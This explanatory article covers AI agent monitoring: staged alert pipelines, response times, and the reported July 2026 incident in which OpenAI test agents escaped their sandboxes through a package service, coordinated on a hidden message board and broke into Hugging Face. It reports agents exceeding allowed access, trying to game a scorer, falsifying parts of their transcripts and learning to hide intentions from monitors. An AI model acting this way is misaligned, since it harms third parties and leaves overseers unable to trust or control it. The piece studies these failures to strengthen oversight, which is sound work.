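Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar designs, mainly for catching misuse by users. In January 2026, Anthropic described a system in which a probe screens every exchange and a stronger classifier examines the suspicious ones. Google DeepMind reported the same month that combining probes with a language-model classifier worked well for Gemini and took little compute, but that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. This is a concern for agents, whose transcripts can be very long. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning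 to catch misbehaviour by the model itself.

### Ten harmful runs in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose a developer runs an agent a million times and ten of those runs are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 9 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones. In general, if a proportion π of runs is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

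share of alerts that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Here π is 0.00001, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. If a person needed ten minutes for each alert, finding the nine harmful runs would take almost 1,700 hours.

The developer could add a second stage that examines only the flagged runs. If it also keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real alerts remain among 108, which take 18 hours to review. A third stage with the same rates would leave hardly any false alarms:

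| After stage | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

But each stage also discards some harmful runs, so three stages miss almost three of the original ten. Later stages can remove false alarms but can't recover a run that an earlier stage dismissed, so it makes sense to give the first stage a low threshold, as OpenAI does with its probes.

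Some alerts take much longer than ten minutes to investigate. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how three outside investigators studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for other analysis and experiments. At that price, investigating all 10,000 alerts from the first stage would cost about $3 million, compared with about $33,000 for the 108 that survive the second. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable, so even a thorough automated review can be wrong.

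### Why the stages may make the same mistakes

The reduction from 10,000 false alerts to 100 assumes that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's. This is doubtful, because the only harmless runs the second stage receives are those the first has already flagged. An agent doing an authorised security test may write attack code and handle passwords, which could lead both the probes and the reviewer to flag it. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and a person would have to find the 8 real ones among them.

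The stages can also share blind spots, especially if both rely on the agent's written reasoning or use models from the same family. Network logs are more independent evidence because separate software produces them. If an agent connects to an outside server without mentioning it in its reasoning, the connection should still appear in the log, provided the log is kept where the agent can't change it. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

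A developer can check how much the stages overlap by running both on the same set of known violations and difficult harmless cases. Measuring each stage separately and multiplying the results would hide any overlap.

### Response time as part of containment

An alert doesn't limit an agent until somebody, or some program, acts on it. Monitoring prevents a particular harm only if

time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm.

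NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for advanced training runs and internal Codex use. High-priority security alerts typically reach its staff within 15 minutes. An agent that misbehaved just after a check could continue for about 45 minutes before a person knew, and longer if the investigation took time. That may be quick enough for an attack that takes a day, but an improper refund takes a second, so to prevent one the airline needs software that checks the refund before it goes through.

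Some of OpenAI's critical alerts pause the agent automatically while the investigation continues. This avoids waiting for a person, but it interrupts harmless work whenever the alert is wrong. In the earlier example, a developer might accept pausing 108 runs to stop 8 harmful ones, but pausing 10,000 runs to stop 9 would be much harder to justify.

The penalties in Baker and colleagues' experiment taught models to hide their intentions. To avoid this, OpenAI keeps monitoring separate from scoring during training. A flagged sample keeps the same reward and stays in training.

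The drawback is that training may reinforce the misbehaviour if it earned a high score. OpenAI also tracks how flags change over a training run to help decide whether to continue it. This could still favour models that raise fewer flags, including ones that hide misbehaviour better, though the pressure is probably much weaker than if every flagged sample were penalised.

### The attack on Hugging Face

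In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a specified vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

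According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents began communicating through a shared service that supplied their software packages, and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked passwords and security flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

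OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because the specified vulnerability couldn't be exploited.

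The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

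If that is right, the attack resulted from a goal combined with a false belief. The case resembles that of the two airline agents, which shared a goal but had different expectations of the booking software. An overseer who knew that the agents wanted a passing score could have predicted some cheating. She would also have needed to know what they believed about the scorer to understand why they continued after finding the flags.

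### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the package service, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

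On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline. They fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the agents' communication mattered, and agents reached the internet again the following day.

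Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, this time about unusual activity on its internal systems, and staff made the connection on 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

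A faster detector would have made little difference in June, because staff had the alert and let the test continue. A developer can make this less likely by deciding in advance which findings require a pause. For example, any unauthorised communication between agents could stop the test until somebody explains it. This would cause some unnecessary interruptions, but the person on call wouldn't have to judge under pressure whether unfamiliar behaviour was serious.

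### A replay and a live test

OpenAI later ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from the incident. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The second interval matters more for containment because it would have given staff more than a day to investigate and stop the agents.

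But OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after the incident and knew what they needed to catch. Diario TI reports that OpenAI hadn't turned on its misalignment monitors for the original tests. This means the replay doesn't separate the benefit of better monitors from the benefit of using monitors at all. Diario TI also notes that nobody had published an independent validation of the replay.

A replay of one incident also can't measure the false-alarm rate. To estimate how many alerts staff would have received that week, OpenAI would need to run the same monitors, with the same thresholds, on ordinary work. And the replay assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they didn't do in June.

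OpenAI had used replays before, when it redeployed a model that works for long periods. It reported that new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's past misaligned actions, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Replays are a good way to check that a developer has fixed a known problem, but an agent may cause the next incident in a different way.

A September 2026 case was a better test of the response, because staff didn't know it was coming. OpenAI had already announced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. During a training run, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions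 during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it improved containment.

The model still had up to 18 minutes of internet access before anyone looked at the alert, which would be too long if it could do serious damage in its first few minutes online. But this was far shorter than the 11 days between the agents' internet access on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. We can't tell from one success how many escapes the monitors missed, and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the system as it stood in July. In November, OpenAI began a programme in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

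### What knowing the assigned task added

Information about an agent's task can help a monitor interpret the agent's actions. An ExploitGym agent is supposed to attack its target program, so a monitor that looked for any hacking would flag every run. If the monitor is told which program is the target, it can look for attacks on anything else. Reading the agents' reasoning would also have helped, since Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

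The same knowledge can also make a warning easier to dismiss. When staff traced the network scan in June to a hacking test, they may have assumed that scanning was normal for such a test. To avoid this mistake, they would have needed a statement of what the task allowed, such as "attack this program and contact nothing else", as well as its goal.

Giving agents clearer limits may also change what they do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI also tested a model that reviews risky tool calls before they take effect. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI examined. Because the reviewing model can block calls, it could have prevented some of the damage before staff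 responded.

An agent's goal did little to predict whether it would cause trouble, because all the agents were working on the same kind of test. Whether an agent could succeed by permitted means was a much better predictor. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI could have used this information to decide which runs to watch most closely or end early, even without knowing what the agents would try next.

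Network limits don't require such forecasts. If the sandbox had blocked every route to the internet, the agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face, whatever their goals or beliefs. OpenAI had blocked direct access but connected the agents to a package service that could reach the internet. Under a complete block, the agents would have lacked software they needed for some tasks unless OpenAI had supplied it in advance. The block also wouldn't have protected the internal systems that the agents attacked, which needed their own barriers.

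Limits can also make a task impossible, which seems to have been part of the problem. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but didn't give it internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for another way to get the files and eventually tried to attack the package service. Before starting a run, a developer can check that the agent can finish the task within its limits, and give it a way to report when it can't.
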